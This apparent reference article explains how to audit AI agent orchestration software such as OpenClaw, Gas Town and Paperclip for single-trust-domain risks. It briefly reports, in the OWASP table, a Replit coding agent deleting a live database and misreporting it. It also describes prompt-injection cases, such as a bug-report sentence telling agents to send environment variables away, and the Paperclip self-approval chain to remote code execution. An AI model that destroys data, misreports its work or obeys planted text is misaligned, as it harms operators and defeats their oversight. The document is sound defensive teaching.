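# Security review of early-stage agent orchestration software: what a basic audit checks when everything shares one trust domain

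## What agent orchestration software does and what a basic audit is

Agent orchestration software, or an orchestrator, starts AI agents, gives them work and tools, and passes messages between them. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, taken from the programmer Simon Willison. Through its tools, an agent can run commands, edit files and use online accounts, always on the authority of a person or team called the operator. A security review of an orchestrator examines what someone could do with that access if an agent went wrong or came under a stranger's influence, and whether the operator could later work out what had happened.

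Many young projects put the operator, the agents and their tools into a single trust domain, a set of people, processes and machines that accept each other's requests without further proof. This is reasonable in some settings and dangerous in others, and reviewers often encounter it because there are so many young projects. In *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, Hu (2026) read the source code and technical documents of 70 public agent projects and found that measures to isolate agents were common but usually of moderate strength, while rigorous audit facilities were rare. The best-known project of this kind is OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant that runs on the user's own machine. It was released in November 2025 and was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub by May 2026, according to Pirch and colleagues.

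### One task, from the order to the changed file

For example, a developer might run an orchestrator on a workstation and have it start five coding agents, all under the developer's own user account. The agents share a task file, which is a list of work that any of them can read and change. They also share two secrets. One is the API key under which calls to the model provider are billed, stored in an environment variable (a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts). The other is a GitHub token that can write to every repository the developer has. The developer gives orders through a web dashboard on the same machine, and a folder holds third-party skills, which are add-ons for agents.

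The developer types "The invoice export prints dates in the wrong order. Fix it." into the dashboard. The instruction goes to the control plane, the part of an orchestrator that accepts instructions and configuration. Some projects call it the gateway. OpenClaw's gateway is one long-running process. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the desktop app, command line and web interface all connect to it, by default at an address that only the local machine can reach. The gateway also checks callers' credentials and sets which tools agents may use, according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*. In the developer's much simpler setup, the control plane is the program behind the dashboard. It adds a line to the task file, and one of the five agents picks up the task.

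The orchestrator first assembles a prompt. Pirch and colleagues, who trace the same process with a request to put a weather forecast into a spreadsheet, list its contents as standing instructions, the chat history, stored memories, descriptions of the available tools and skills, and the request itself. The orchestrator sends the prompt to the model, which returns a structured call to a tool, in this case the file reader, with the path of the export script as its argument. The orchestrator runs the tool, appends the result to the list of messages and sends the longer list back to the model. The next tool call edits one line, and the one after that runs the tests. When the model signals that it has finished, or the loop reaches its maximum number of steps, the orchestrator sends a closing message to the dashboard.

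The model never touches the disk itself. It outputs text that names a tool and some arguments, and an ordinary program on the workstation carries out the request with whatever rights it has, which here are the developer's own. The mechanism that corrected a date could also have deleted the home folder or pushed a change to a repository unrelated to invoices. This is why an auditor spends little time on the model and most of it on the program that executes the model's requests. Pirch and colleagues also point out that messages in the middle of the loop can contain sensitive data even when the closing message, the only one many operators look at, contains none.

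### Tools, MCP and skills

A tool is a program that takes a defined set of arguments. Orchestrators ship with a few core tools, for files and shell commands, and get others from outside, mostly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to external data and software. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and supplies a list of their names, plain-language descriptions and arguments. The orchestrator shows this list to the model and, when the model picks a tool, sends the server a call. The sample call in the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the July version names a tool, "search", and gives it the query "otters". According to the same announcement, the main MCP software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month.

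The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that a human be able to refuse any tool call, that the application show the arguments before sending them, and that it log tool use. These are only recommendations, marked "SHOULD", and the specification explicitly does not prescribe any particular way of involving the user. An orchestrator can therefore support MCP correctly whether it asks the user before every call or never asks, and an auditor can find out which it does only from its code and settings.

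A skill consists mainly of instructions. Anthropic introduced its Agent Skills format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). In this format, a skill is a folder with one required text file and optional scripts. At startup, the agent loads only each skill's name and description. When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the full instructions and may then run the scripts. So the agent that fixed the invoice export had already read the name and description of every skill in its skills folder, including those written by strangers.

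A skill's text describes how to reach a goal, and the model chooses the tool calls at run time, so the same skill can lead to different actions in different contexts. Pirch and colleagues call it a common misconception that a skill is a small program whose steps can be checked in advance. Bundled scripts are easier to review because they are code, but they run with the agent's rights. Marketplaces offered more than a million skills when Pirch and colleagues wrote.

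### Prompt injection, and how flaws get published

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. Suppose a stranger adds a sentence to a public bug report in the invoice repository, telling coding assistants to send their environment variables to a certain web address. The agent reads that sentence when it opens the report to understand the bug. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* attributes the weakness to language models receiving the operator's instructions and the stranger's sentence in a single stream of tokens, with no reliable way to mark one as a command and the other as data. Adding "ignore suspicious instructions" to the prompt helps somewhat, but the same model processes that line, and later text can override it.

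Flaws in the software around the model are tracked more systematically. An advisory is a published notice of a security flaw. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a standard identifier for a flaw, and a CVSS score rates its severity from 0 to 10, with 7.0 and above counting as high and 9.0 and above as critical. For example, Help Net Security reports a score of 9.6 for CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in widely used MCP software that let attackers run their own commands on a victim's machine. Pirch and colleagues counted over 100 CVEs in OpenClaw by May 2026, 5 of them critical and 41 high.

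A typical advisory is short. One for OpenClaw in OSV (2026), a public database of flaws in open-source software, concerns agents changing the orchestrator's own configuration. It lists the fixed version (2026.4.23), the code change, a severity of "high", and a description of the fix, which replaced a list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones.

Advisories cover only what a project accepts as a flaw. OpenClaw's trust model lists the kinds of reports that its maintainers close without action, including prompt injection that does not also bypass a policy, a login or a sandbox (a confined environment for running code). Such an injection could still cause an operator to lose data. A lack of advisories is therefore weak evidence of safety, and an auditor has to examine the software itself.

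### What a basic audit involves

A basic audit takes a day or two. The auditor reads the code and configuration, installs the project according to its instructions with the default settings, and tests it. The tests check whether the dashboard requires a password, whether a command that an agent runs can print the model key, what the log contains after the invoice fix, and whether the agent could have edited that log. The result is a list of findings, each of which describes a gap, its class and the evidence for it, which may be as little as a file name and a line number.

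People often use "audit" for three other exercises with different aims. In a penetration test, testers attack a running installation and chain weaknesses together until they get in or run out of time. A basic audit does not need to break in, since code that plainly never checks a password is evidence enough. A compliance review compares an organisation's practice with a law or written standard, and much of its material (policies, named officers, retention periods) does not exist in a project with one developer. A test of the model's behaviour measures how often a given model obeys planted instructions. That rate is useful, but it can change with every new model, while the damage an agent could do by obeying such instructions depends mainly on its accounts, files and network access. OpenClaw's stated priorities reflect this. The operator should first settle who can talk to the agent, then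 where it can act, and consider the model last, while following the rule "assume the model can be manipulated".

Part of a basic audit can be automated. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* documents a built-in command for use after any configuration change and before opening the software to a network. Its checks include whether strangers can trigger the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, the plain version only reads settings and files, and a "deep" version also probes the running gateway. A repair option makes a few safe changes, such as tightening file permissions.

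A command like this is a good way to start a review, but it checks an installation against the project's own assumptions. By default, any OpenClaw agent that runs outside a sandbox can read the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway and send messages to them. The command reports this as information, and as a warning only when it finds signs that people who do not trust each other share the gateway. An outside auditor would record the default either way, then check whether the assumption behind it holds for that operator.

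### Published checklists and the deployments they assume

Nobody has to start from a blank page. The usual starting point is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP (2025) drew on more than 100 contributors for it and had an outside board review the result. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by the list's co-lead, illustrates each entry:

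| Entry | What goes wrong | Illustration from Sotiropoulos |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | An assistant asked to summarise an email thread sends the thread to an attacker |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Told to "clean old items", an agent deletes valid records |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with more authority than it should have | A minor agent inherits a powerful GitHub token and makes a private repository public |
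| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside component brings in hostile behaviour | A GitHub tool's output suggests further actions, and the agent performs them |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | A web page gets the agent Auto-GPT to download and run a script |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False material stays in what the agent remembers | Text planted in Gemini's memory distorts answers weeks later |
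| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages | A fake agent registers with a copied description and receives instructions |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through linked agents | A false alarm makes defence agents shut down a healthy network |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve what a confident agent recommends | A finance worker approves a fraudulent payment that an agent called safe |
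| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | A coding agent at the company Replit deletes a live database and misreports it |

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) named a real incident for six of its ten entries. The four without one included ASI07 and ASI08, the two entries about agents affecting each other and the most specific to orchestrators. According to Help Net Security, OWASP's 2026 survey of the field ties nearly every category to CVEs, vendor notices or breach reports, and OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten.

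A companion list covers applications built on language models in general. For its 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) checked the experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection stayed first and that excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more access or freedom than its job needs, rose from sixth the year before to third. That ranking is a fair argument for an auditor with two days to look at permissions early.

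Both lists are written mainly for organisations. Their examples feature finance departments and company email, and the remedies in the slides include continuous monitoring and regular attack exercises, which require staff. Sotiropoulos sorts deployments into eight kinds, from a vendor's self-contained assistant to networks of agents spread across companies, and names the entries that matter most for each. The developer's orchestrator fits three of these kinds, because it is a coding tool, runs several agents together and takes in third-party add-ons. The entries for those three kinds together cover all ten, so the sorting does not shorten the developer's list.

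A more basic mismatch is that the list is written for agents with separate identities and different privileges. In its example for ASI03, the harm begins when a token leaks from a trusted agent to one with fewer privileges. The developer's five agents can all use the GitHub token from the moment they start. Remedies such as tokens tied to one workflow, or agents that authenticate to each other, also depend on separate identities. An auditor who marks them "missing" is right, but adding them would achieve little while all five agents run under one account and can read the same files.

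## What a single trust domain is, and when the assumption holds

Any of the developer's five agents can add a task to the shared task file, and the next free agent carries it out without checking who wrote it. The program that runs shell commands for the agents checks nothing either, and GitHub requires only a token that all five agents hold. The developer, the agents and these programs form one trust domain because they accept each other's requests without further proof.

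The word "further" matters because a domain can still check callers when they connect. OpenClaw's gateway requires a password, a token or a paired device from anyone who connects, then trusts that caller for the whole gateway. The words "each other" matter because the trust must be mutual. The administrator of a rented server can read everything a customer stores on it, but the customer cannot touch the administrator's files. The customer depends on the administrator completely, but the trust is not mutual, so the two do not share a trust domain.

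Membership in a trust domain also extends through chains of requests. If the shell program runs any command an agent sends, and the agent follows any instructions in the task file, then anyone who can write to the task file can run shell commands. To find everyone in a domain, an auditor starts with the most powerful component, identifies whose requests it carries out, and repeats this for each of those parties until no new ones turn up. The resulting list is often longer than the operator expected.

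### Perimeters, accounts, tenants and identity providers

A network perimeter encloses the machines that a firewall treats as internal. It can be wider than a trust domain. For example, a game on the developer's workstation is inside the perimeter, but a dashboard that requires a password will reject its requests. The perimeter can also be narrower, as when an OpenClaw user pairs a Mac in another building as a node, which lets the gateway run commands on it. OpenClaw treats the gateway and node as one operator trust domain wherever they are.

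Operating systems and online services attach rights to accounts. Programs running under one operating-system account can usually read each other's files, so it is hard to keep two trust domains inside one account. But a single domain often covers many accounts. The developer's domain, for example, covers a workstation login, a GitHub account and a billing account with the model provider. In May 2026 OpenClaw advised companies to run a shared agent under its own operating-system user with its own browser profile, and never to sign it in to a personal Apple or Google account, because that would give the agent access to personal data.

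A tenant is a customer or group whose data a host has promised to keep separate from other customers' data. Under the design in OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting*, every tenant gets a complete copy of the software, called a cell, with its own container, credentials and stored state, so each tenant is a separate trust domain. All tenants must still trust whoever runs the host, because that person can read any cell's data, and OpenClaw lists protection against a compromised host as a non-goal.

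Specialists in identity management use "trust domain" in a different sense. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, defines it as a security boundary managed by a single identity provider, a service that checks who users are and issues tokens to prove it. (Kolhe works at Okta, which sells such services.) SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs verifiable identities, uses the term similarly, for a person, department or organisation that runs its own identity infrastructure. Members of such a domain, such as a company's employees, can prove to each other who they are, but they need not do what the others ask.

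Kolhe's main example fits both vocabularies. In August 2025 attackers stole the tokens of Drift, a sales chat agent, and used them to read Salesforce data belonging to more than 700 companies. Each company had its own identity provider, so in Kolhe's terms the attackers crossed more than 700 trust domains. Drift revoked its credentials on 20 August, but Cloudflare, one of the companies, did not learn of the theft until 23 August. In the terms of this reference, each company's Salesforce system was set up to accept Drift's requests, so anyone who held Drift's tokens could give it orders.

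The nearest official term is *security domain*, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines as a domain that implements a security policy and is administered by a single authority. The definition doesn't specify whether the parts inside check each other, so a bank's network can be one security domain and still have many internal checks. A single trust domain, by definition, has none that matter.

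### What OpenClaw and Gas Town declare

OpenClaw's rule is one trust boundary per gateway. The boundary can contain a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system users or on separate machines. As a result, everyone who can message an agent with tools can use those tools through it, and anyone who can change the gateway's configuration folder counts as an operator.

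The project's documentation also has a "boundary matrix", a table of controls with the misreading that each tends to attract. Four of its rows, in plainer words:

| Control | What it does | What people mistake it for |
|---|---|---|
| Session key | Selects the conversation a message belongs to | Proof that the sender may see that conversation |
| Prompt and content guardrails | Make abuse of the model less likely | A login, so that any prompt injection counts as breaking in |
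| Node pairing | Lets an operator run commands on another device | Access for an untrusted remote user |
| Session visibility setting | Determines how far agents can see into each other's sessions | A wall between tenants |

The session key causes the most trouble in practice. It is a label the gateway uses to load the right history, and nothing checks whether the person or agent using it is allowed to see that history. A developer who blogs as liyouqi tried to keep 5 to 20 people apart on one gateway with session keys and tenant numbers, concluded that this was "the wrong layer", and replaced it with several isolated OpenClaw containers on one machine.

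How much a flaw matters depends on which trust domain the project has declared. An OSV advisory for versions up to 2026.2.14 describes session tools that could expose one user's transcripts to another. It rates the practical impact as limited for a single agent or a trusted environment, and treats the flaw as a concern only for shared agents in less trusted settings. The fix was a setting that restricts visibility. In the trust model as of September 2026, that setting defaults to its widest value, which is consistent with the declared domain but may surprise people who have read only the advisory.

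The *Security Policy* for Gas Town, an experimental orchestrator for coordinating many agents, declares much less. According to its scope note, workers run in separate tmux sessions (tmux is a program that keeps several terminals open at once) but share access to the file system. They can push code to the remote repositories that the user has configured, and they execute shell commands as the user who started them. The project keeps data about their work in folders named .beads. The note doesn't use the word "trust" or define who may give orders. A reader can easily infer that every worker can do whatever the user can do, but the note doesn't state this.

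The policy also recommends reviewing agents' output before pushing it to production branches, but the workers can push by themselves, so that review happens only if they wait for it. Its recommendation to set suitable permissions on the remote repository is stronger because a different machine enforces those permissions.

*nanoMuse* (2026), which describes an open-source personal agent, is more explicit than either. It lists as a limitation that the component vetting the agent's actions runs in the agent's own trust domain, so compromising the device compromises the agent.

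### The argument that internal checks add nothing

Projects seldom write out the reasoning behind a single-trust-domain design. It can be reconstructed in four premises:

1. Everyone who can give orders already holds the operator's full authority.
2. Every component runs with that authority, so no component can enforce a check on another.
3. Nothing outside the domain can direct anything inside it.
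4. The deployment stays as designed.

Checks between members of the domain therefore add no security. Suppose the file tool required a password before deleting anything. The operator would know the password, and a hijacked component could read it or replace the file tool. Strangers cannot make requests at all, and none of this will change in the next month.

This argument works well for much ordinary software. Nobody expects the delete command on a personal laptop to ask for credentials. But the argument only covers people who intend harm. A confirmation prompt before an agent empties a folder can catch an honest mistake even when all four premises are true.

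Premise 2 depends on privilege separation, which is how a project splits its software into processes and accounts. The other three premises concern what the agents read and who uses them, so an auditor can check those premises mostly by asking questions.

### Text from outside the domain

GitHub has described a case where premise 3, that nothing outside can direct anything inside, stopped holding. GitHub Actions runs scripts in response to events in a repository, for example tests after every change. By default, everything in an action runs in the same trust domain. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) calls this a feature for deterministic automation, because the steps can share tools and files freely and run fast. A bug report can't change the steps of a build script that processes it, because they were fixed in advance. If an agent replaces the script, the agent may take its next step from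 the bug report. GitHub's engineers therefore designed their agent product on the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it should not, and they kept secrets away from it.

Most of what a coding agent reads comes from outside. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a safer harness for coding agents, sorts the inputs to a developer's session into trusted and untrusted. The trusted inputs are the user's request, the system prompt that the developer configured, and the user's private settings. The untrusted inputs are file contents, command output, and any configuration file that a contributor to the project could change. In the invoice task, the sentence about the date order was trusted, but the export script and the test results were not, even if the developer had written nearly all of that code, because other contributors' lines arrive in the same files.

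Once an agent follows a sentence planted in a public bug report, the stranger who wrote it has joined the trust domain without a password or an account. Premise 3 is false for any orchestrator whose agents read the web, incoming mail, public issue trackers or skills written by other people. (Web pages can sometimes also send requests straight to programs on the same machine, a separate way in that the next section covers.)

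Models are getting better at ignoring planted instructions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design study on running agents in server clusters, acknowledges this and answers that controls outside the model limit the damage from injections that still succeed. Better models do change the question, because some operators can accept a low success rate even though it falls short of the "nothing" in Premise 3. If an agent holds only a copy of a public repository on a throwaway machine, a rare success does almost no harm. If it holds a token that can write to every repository the developer owns, one success may be enough to do serious damage.

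Premise 3 can still be true. It holds for an agent that sorts the operator's own notes and has no internet access, third-party skills or MCP servers, though few people install an orchestrator for that.

OpenClaw's maintainers do not rely on the premise consistently. An OSV advisory, rated medium, describes how a model that had followed injected text could make lasting changes to the operator's settings, including the sandbox policy, the gateway's login and the configuration of MCP servers. It classifies the flaw as a "model-to-operator guard bypass". The similar OSV advisory from the previous section traces its flaw to a list of forbidden settings that maintainers updated by hand and that did not keep up with the new settings added to the software.

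A guard between the model and the operator makes sense only if the model is not fully inside the operator's trust domain. OpenClaw's rule of one trust boundary per gateway therefore covers only which people may share a gateway. The maintainers still assume that an outsider may be steering the model. An auditor who takes the rule to mean that everything behind the gateway is mutually trusted will mark real flaws as intended behaviour.

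### When a team uses a tool built for one person

In May 2026, OpenClaw's security guidance assumed a "single-user, personal-assistant model". It accepted, as an exception, an agent shared by one company team, provided that everyone was inside the same trust boundary and the agent did only company work. Between July and September, the normal scope became "a single operator, or a team whose members trust each other", and OpenClaw listed group chats and multi-user operation as supported uses.

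The way people used the software had changed first. OpenClaw explains in its version 2.0 announcement that its staff wanted to share and hand over tasks, but could not bring in a colleague without losing the context the assistant already had. Shared sessions solved this and made the software "a multiplayer experience". Premise 4, that the deployment stays as designed, failed here because the tool was useful and people wanted to use it together.

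Premise 1 is harder to judge, because trusting a colleague is different from giving that colleague one's own authority. Suppose a designer whom the developer trusts entirely joins the team and starts sending requests to the agents. The designer could not push to the payments repository last week but now can, by asking an agent to do it. According to OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode*, everyone who can operate an agent can make it do anything that the agent can do. A single trust domain therefore gives every team member the agent's authority, whether or not they had it before. This changes nothing if the agent has only accounts that the whole team already shared, but if it runs on one member's laptop with that member's logins, everyone else gains that member's rights, and the member may not have noticed.

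The interface can hide the fact that users share one trust domain. In OpenClaw's multi-user mode, sessions have creators and owners, a person can set a session to read-only or draft for other signed-in people, and only the creator or an administrator may archive it. Some of these rules restrict what colleagues can do through the dashboard, but OpenClaw classes ownership, sidebar visibility and presence indicators as usability features. It also describes the personal model accounts users can add as a convenience "inside one trust domain". A team member who sees private-looking sessions under their own name could easily assume more privacy than the software provides.

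The evidence suggests that the model itself cannot reliably keep colleagues' information apart. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers train most language models on conversations with one user, so the models have no reliable way to track who may know what. It cites Mireshghallah and colleagues, who measured leakage of roughly 40% when agents summarised meetings between several parties, even with explicit privacy instructions in the prompt. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports leaks under social engineering in a benchmark built on invented people and organisations, and concludes that authorisation checks belong outside the model. Newer models may leak less, but they would still make a judgement each time, whereas an access check gives the same answer however persuasively someone asks.

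*Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied the kind of mixed deployment that OpenClaw advises against. OpenClaw agents shared Discord servers with their owners and, in some cases, with other agents and people. The agents had unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. In that setup, only the model's judgement prevents a non-owner's message from causing a command to run on the machine.

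Trust domains also grow in ways that people don't usually think of as adding a user. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of the research, describes several: people share an account or a conversation, separate users become connected through a common memory or other shared back-end, and information about people who never used the assistant enters through the user's mail and files. nanoMuse adds another, because users who sync conversations between devices store the text on a relay server, which the project operates unless users host their own.

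By version 1.0.0, in April 2026, Gas Town's README described "Wasteland", a network that links separate installations. Participants post work they want done, claim work from other installations and submit evidence that they finished it. Work described by a stranger can now reach an agent that runs shell commands as the local user. The four-item scope note does not mention the network, and its table of supported versions lists only 0.1.x.

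The United Nations University's *Multi-User OpenClaw* describes the single-user design as correct for a personal assistant on one's own machine and a security failure at the scale of an organisation, which is about the right place to draw the line. The university's team did not change OpenClaw's code. They gave each person a separate workspace, with separate storage and secrets, which in effect restores premise 1 by limiting each trust domain to one person.

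### Giving each agent its own identity

The opposing school rejects the single trust domain even for one operator. AWS's *Design principles* for agent systems recommends giving each agent its own identity and the minimum privileges for its job, and treating every input as untrusted, including input from memory, tools and other agents. Amazon writes, "The agent itself is not a trust boundary". Security engineers call this approach zero trust, meaning that every request must be verified, whatever part of the system it comes from.

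Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes a typical deployment in which the user logs in to the orchestrator, the orchestrator calls a tool, and the tool acts on the orchestrator's request. The user has never agreed to trust that tool, and the tool isn't told which user the request serves. Red Hat proposes exchanging tokens at each step. In the invoice example, the developer would log in to the dashboard and receive a token. When an agent needed to read a bug report, the orchestrator would present that token to an identity provider and request a second, short-lived token valid only for reading with the GitHub tool. The new token would name the developer as the person being served and the orchestrator as the party acting for them. The tool would check the token on every call and would also have to prove, through attestation, that it is running in a trusted state.

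If a bug report now persuades the agent to make a private repository public, the attempt fails because the token permits only reading, and a program outside the agent's control enforces that limit. This is the strongest point for the zero-trust position, and the four-premise argument does not refute it. That argument is about checks between components that all hold the operator's authority. An agent with a narrow token never had that authority, so premise 2 does not apply.

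*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports that Maiti ran nine agents in a healthcare company's production systems for 90 days under zero-trust constraints, with isolated containers, separate processes for handling credentials, and a list of permitted network destinations. Automated security tests during the project produced four high-severity findings. The deployment is evidence that the approach can work for a small fleet in a demanding industry, but it had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many incidents the constraints prevented.

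### What the machinery costs one person

The usual reply is that all this is more work than it is worth for a one-person tool. Red Hat's design needs an identity provider, a policy service and an attestation service on top of the orchestrator, and Red Hat warns that some of the technology is still under development. If the design ran under the same account as the agents, it would achieve as little as OWASP's identity remedies, because the agents could read its administrator password. To get any benefit, the developer would need to set up and maintain a second account or machine.

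Containment also adds daily friction. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* lists the drawbacks of its own layers: blocking outbound connections by default breaks tools that fetch documentation, approval steps slow down repairs, and a separate model that reads untrusted text for the agent loses nuance. GitHub had the same problem because a coding agent needs compilers, interpreters and the state of the repository to do its job, and each of these widens what it can reach.

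The reply is convincing about separate identities but much less so about privileges. Five coding agents that do the same kind of work on the same repositories gain little from five identities with the same rights, apart from clearer records. But the developer could replace the token that covers every repository with one that covers only the invoice repository. This takes a few minutes, needs no new server and greatly reduces what an attacker can achieve with a planted sentence. AWS puts "its own identity" and "minimum privileges" into a single principle, but one person can limit privileges with almost no work, while setting up separate identities takes a lot.

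Separating people is also cheaper than separating agents, and a team saves very little money by putting ten people on one gateway. UNU's platform has 300 to 400 registered users, most of them idle at any moment, and shuts down unused workspaces after 30 minutes, which keeps the infrastructure bill under $450 a month. OpenClaw's tool for creating cells needs one command per tenant, though the project still labels it experimental.

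### Two checks

The auditor first checks whether the project has written down its trust domain. The security policy, README or documentation should state who may give orders, which machines and accounts belong to the domain, and which inputs the agents should not obey. A good example is the threat model of Apache Magpie, a set of agent skills that open-source maintainers run on their own workstations. It states that Magpie has no server, no listening port in its default installation, and no shared state beyond the user's own repositories and trackers. It also assigns a trust level to each input. An auditor can test all of these statements. Gas Town's note is incomplete by this standard because it accurately describes what the workers can do but doesn't state who may direct them.

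If no declaration exists, the auditor drafts one and asks the maintainer to correct it. For the invoice example, it might read: "One developer gives orders through the dashboard on this machine. Five agents act with the developer's rights here and on GitHub. Repository text, command output and third-party skills are untrusted." The auditor can see the gap in this draft before running any test, because agents with full rights read untrusted text and the draft lists no safeguard between the two.

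*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) examines seven crossings that an auditor can use to see whether a declaration is complete: from user to model, from outside content to model, from model to tool, and from agent to files, execution environment, memory and other agents. The declaration should state whether anything checks each crossing. The auditor should then confirm this in the code because, as the paper notes, a framework can offer an approval feature without enforcing authorisation.

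The second check is whether the default installation matches the declared domain. The auditor installs the software the same way the operator did, since defaults can differ between installation methods. OpenClaw's *Security* documents that a regular installation listens only on the local machine and answers unknown senders with a pairing code, while container images listen on an exposed address by default and depend on the operator to configure a login. A few workplace chat channels accept anyone who belongs to the workspace. An operator who reads about the regular installation's defaults but installs the container has a different trust domain from the one described.

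Defaults can also stay the same after a project changes its declared trust domain. OpenClaw's September trust model includes a team in the supported domain, but the setting that lets agents run commands on the host without asking anyone is still described as a "trusted single-operator default". That setting saves time for one person, but in a team of eight it gives each member a shell on the gateway's machine, and the auditor should ask whether all eight know this.

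A few simple tests cover most of this. The auditor lists the addresses the software listens on, sends it a message from an unapproved account, and asks an agent to run a harmless command, noting whether a prompt appears and which operating-system user runs the command. Defaults looser than the declaration are a finding, while tighter ones make the software somewhat less convenient for the operator. The report should also name events that would make the result out of date, such as a second person getting access, an agent joining a group chat, or an upgrade that adds something like Wasteland.

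## Who can reach the control plane

The dashboard on the developer's workstation passes every command it accepts to agents that can do whatever the developer can, and nothing checks the command again. In a single-trust-domain design, nearly all the protection therefore comes from controlling incoming requests.

Access to the control plane depends on three controls, any of which can fail while the other two work. Reachability determines whether a request can get to it. Authentication establishes who is calling, for example with a password. Authorisation determines what that caller may do.

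A control plane can be exposed to the network without its owner noticing, because the software looks the same to the owner either way. A program listens for connections on a port, a numbered entry point on the machine. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, ports that a Docker container publishes pass through Docker's own forwarding rules, so the host's ordinary firewall rules may not cover them. A developer can therefore block a port, see the rule in place and still have the port open to the network. A strong password limits the harm from this mistake, which would otherwise expose everything in the shared trust domain.

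Langflow is an open-source tool for assembling agents and workflows on screen. In 2025, one of its routes (a route is an address in a web service that performs one action) ran any code a caller sent, without requiring a login. Most installations exposed to the internet had logins switched on, according to Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025), but this did not protect the route.

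Langflow also had a flaw in authorisation alone. Versions before 1.9.2 had a route that required a login but never checked whether the requested workflow belonged to the user. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reports that an attacker exploited this from 25 June 2026, running other people's workflows with a prompt to leak the API keys inside them. On a hosted service, the flaw let one customer use another's credentials. Researchers at the security firm Sysdig noted that on a single self-hosted installation it gave the attacker nothing beyond what another Langflow flaw already did.

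### An account that approved its own key

Paperclip is an open-source control plane for running "zero-human companies". One installation can hold several companies, each with its own agents and tasks. Every agent has an adapter that connects it to the place where it works, and one built-in adapter starts a command on the server. *Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, 2026), a report for the security firm Oasis Security, points out that anyone who can add an agent with this adapter and wake it can run code with the server's permissions. Paperclip's developers intended this, so the software's security depends on who can add an agent.

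A flaw in Paperclip's "authenticated" mode, which requires users to sign in, received the maximum severity score of 10.0 because a stranger with no account could end up running commands on the server. By default, anyone could register, and Paperclip did not verify email addresses. The new user could then request a lasting key for Paperclip's command-line program and approve the request themselves. Creating a company directly required an administrator, but importing one from a file required only that key. The imported file could define an agent and the command it would run. When the stranger woke the agent, Paperclip checked that the caller belonged to the agent's company, and the stranger passed because they had imported that company.

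Many command-line tools let the same person start a login in a terminal and approve it in a browser, which is reasonable when an administrator created the account beforehand. In Paperclip, a new user could register and get a lasting key without approval from anyone who already had access.

Layani traces the import flaw to a mismatch between two operations that do the same thing. The import route treated the file as data to move, although its contents determined which programs would run. Paperclip's fix applies the same check to the import and its preview. Importing a new company requires an administrator, and importing into an existing company requires access to that company.

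The original report of the flaw, published as GitHub's *paperclip Vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Import Authorization Bypass* (2026), argues that this repair alone would not be enough. With the import route closed, a stranger could still obtain a key, read agents' configurations, approve or reject other companies' pending requests and wait for another flaw to exploit. The report therefore also recommends that Paperclip close registration by default, verify email addresses and refuse self-approval.

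Paperclip tightened several other routes but kept open registration because its onboarding relies on it. Layani lists no fix for self-approval. Open registration makes sense for a service that expects strangers, but the reporter's defaults are safer for a tool that one developer installs on a server, especially since the deployment guide omitted the setting that closes registration.

GitHub's advisory lists 2026.410.0 as the fixed version, but Layani and *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* in Infosecurity Magazine give 2026.416.0. An auditor should require the later version and still test the import route.

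### Routes with no check, and routes meant to have none

Paperclip's next flaw, rated 8.3, was simpler. When a request arrived without a login, the software marked it as anonymous and passed it on, relying on each route to reject it, but several routes didn't. One showed the tasks linked to an agent's run to anyone who knew the run's identifier, even if the run belonged to another company. Others returned the instructions that teach agents to use Paperclip, or the installation's version and mode. Little of this information was dangerous alone, but it helped an attacker work out what to try next.

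Layani recommends the opposite default, in which the software refuses every request without a login except on a short list of public routes. Developers will still forget to list some public pages, but those pages won't load without a login, so a user will soon report them. A forgotten login check is harder to notice because the page works for everyone and no one complains.

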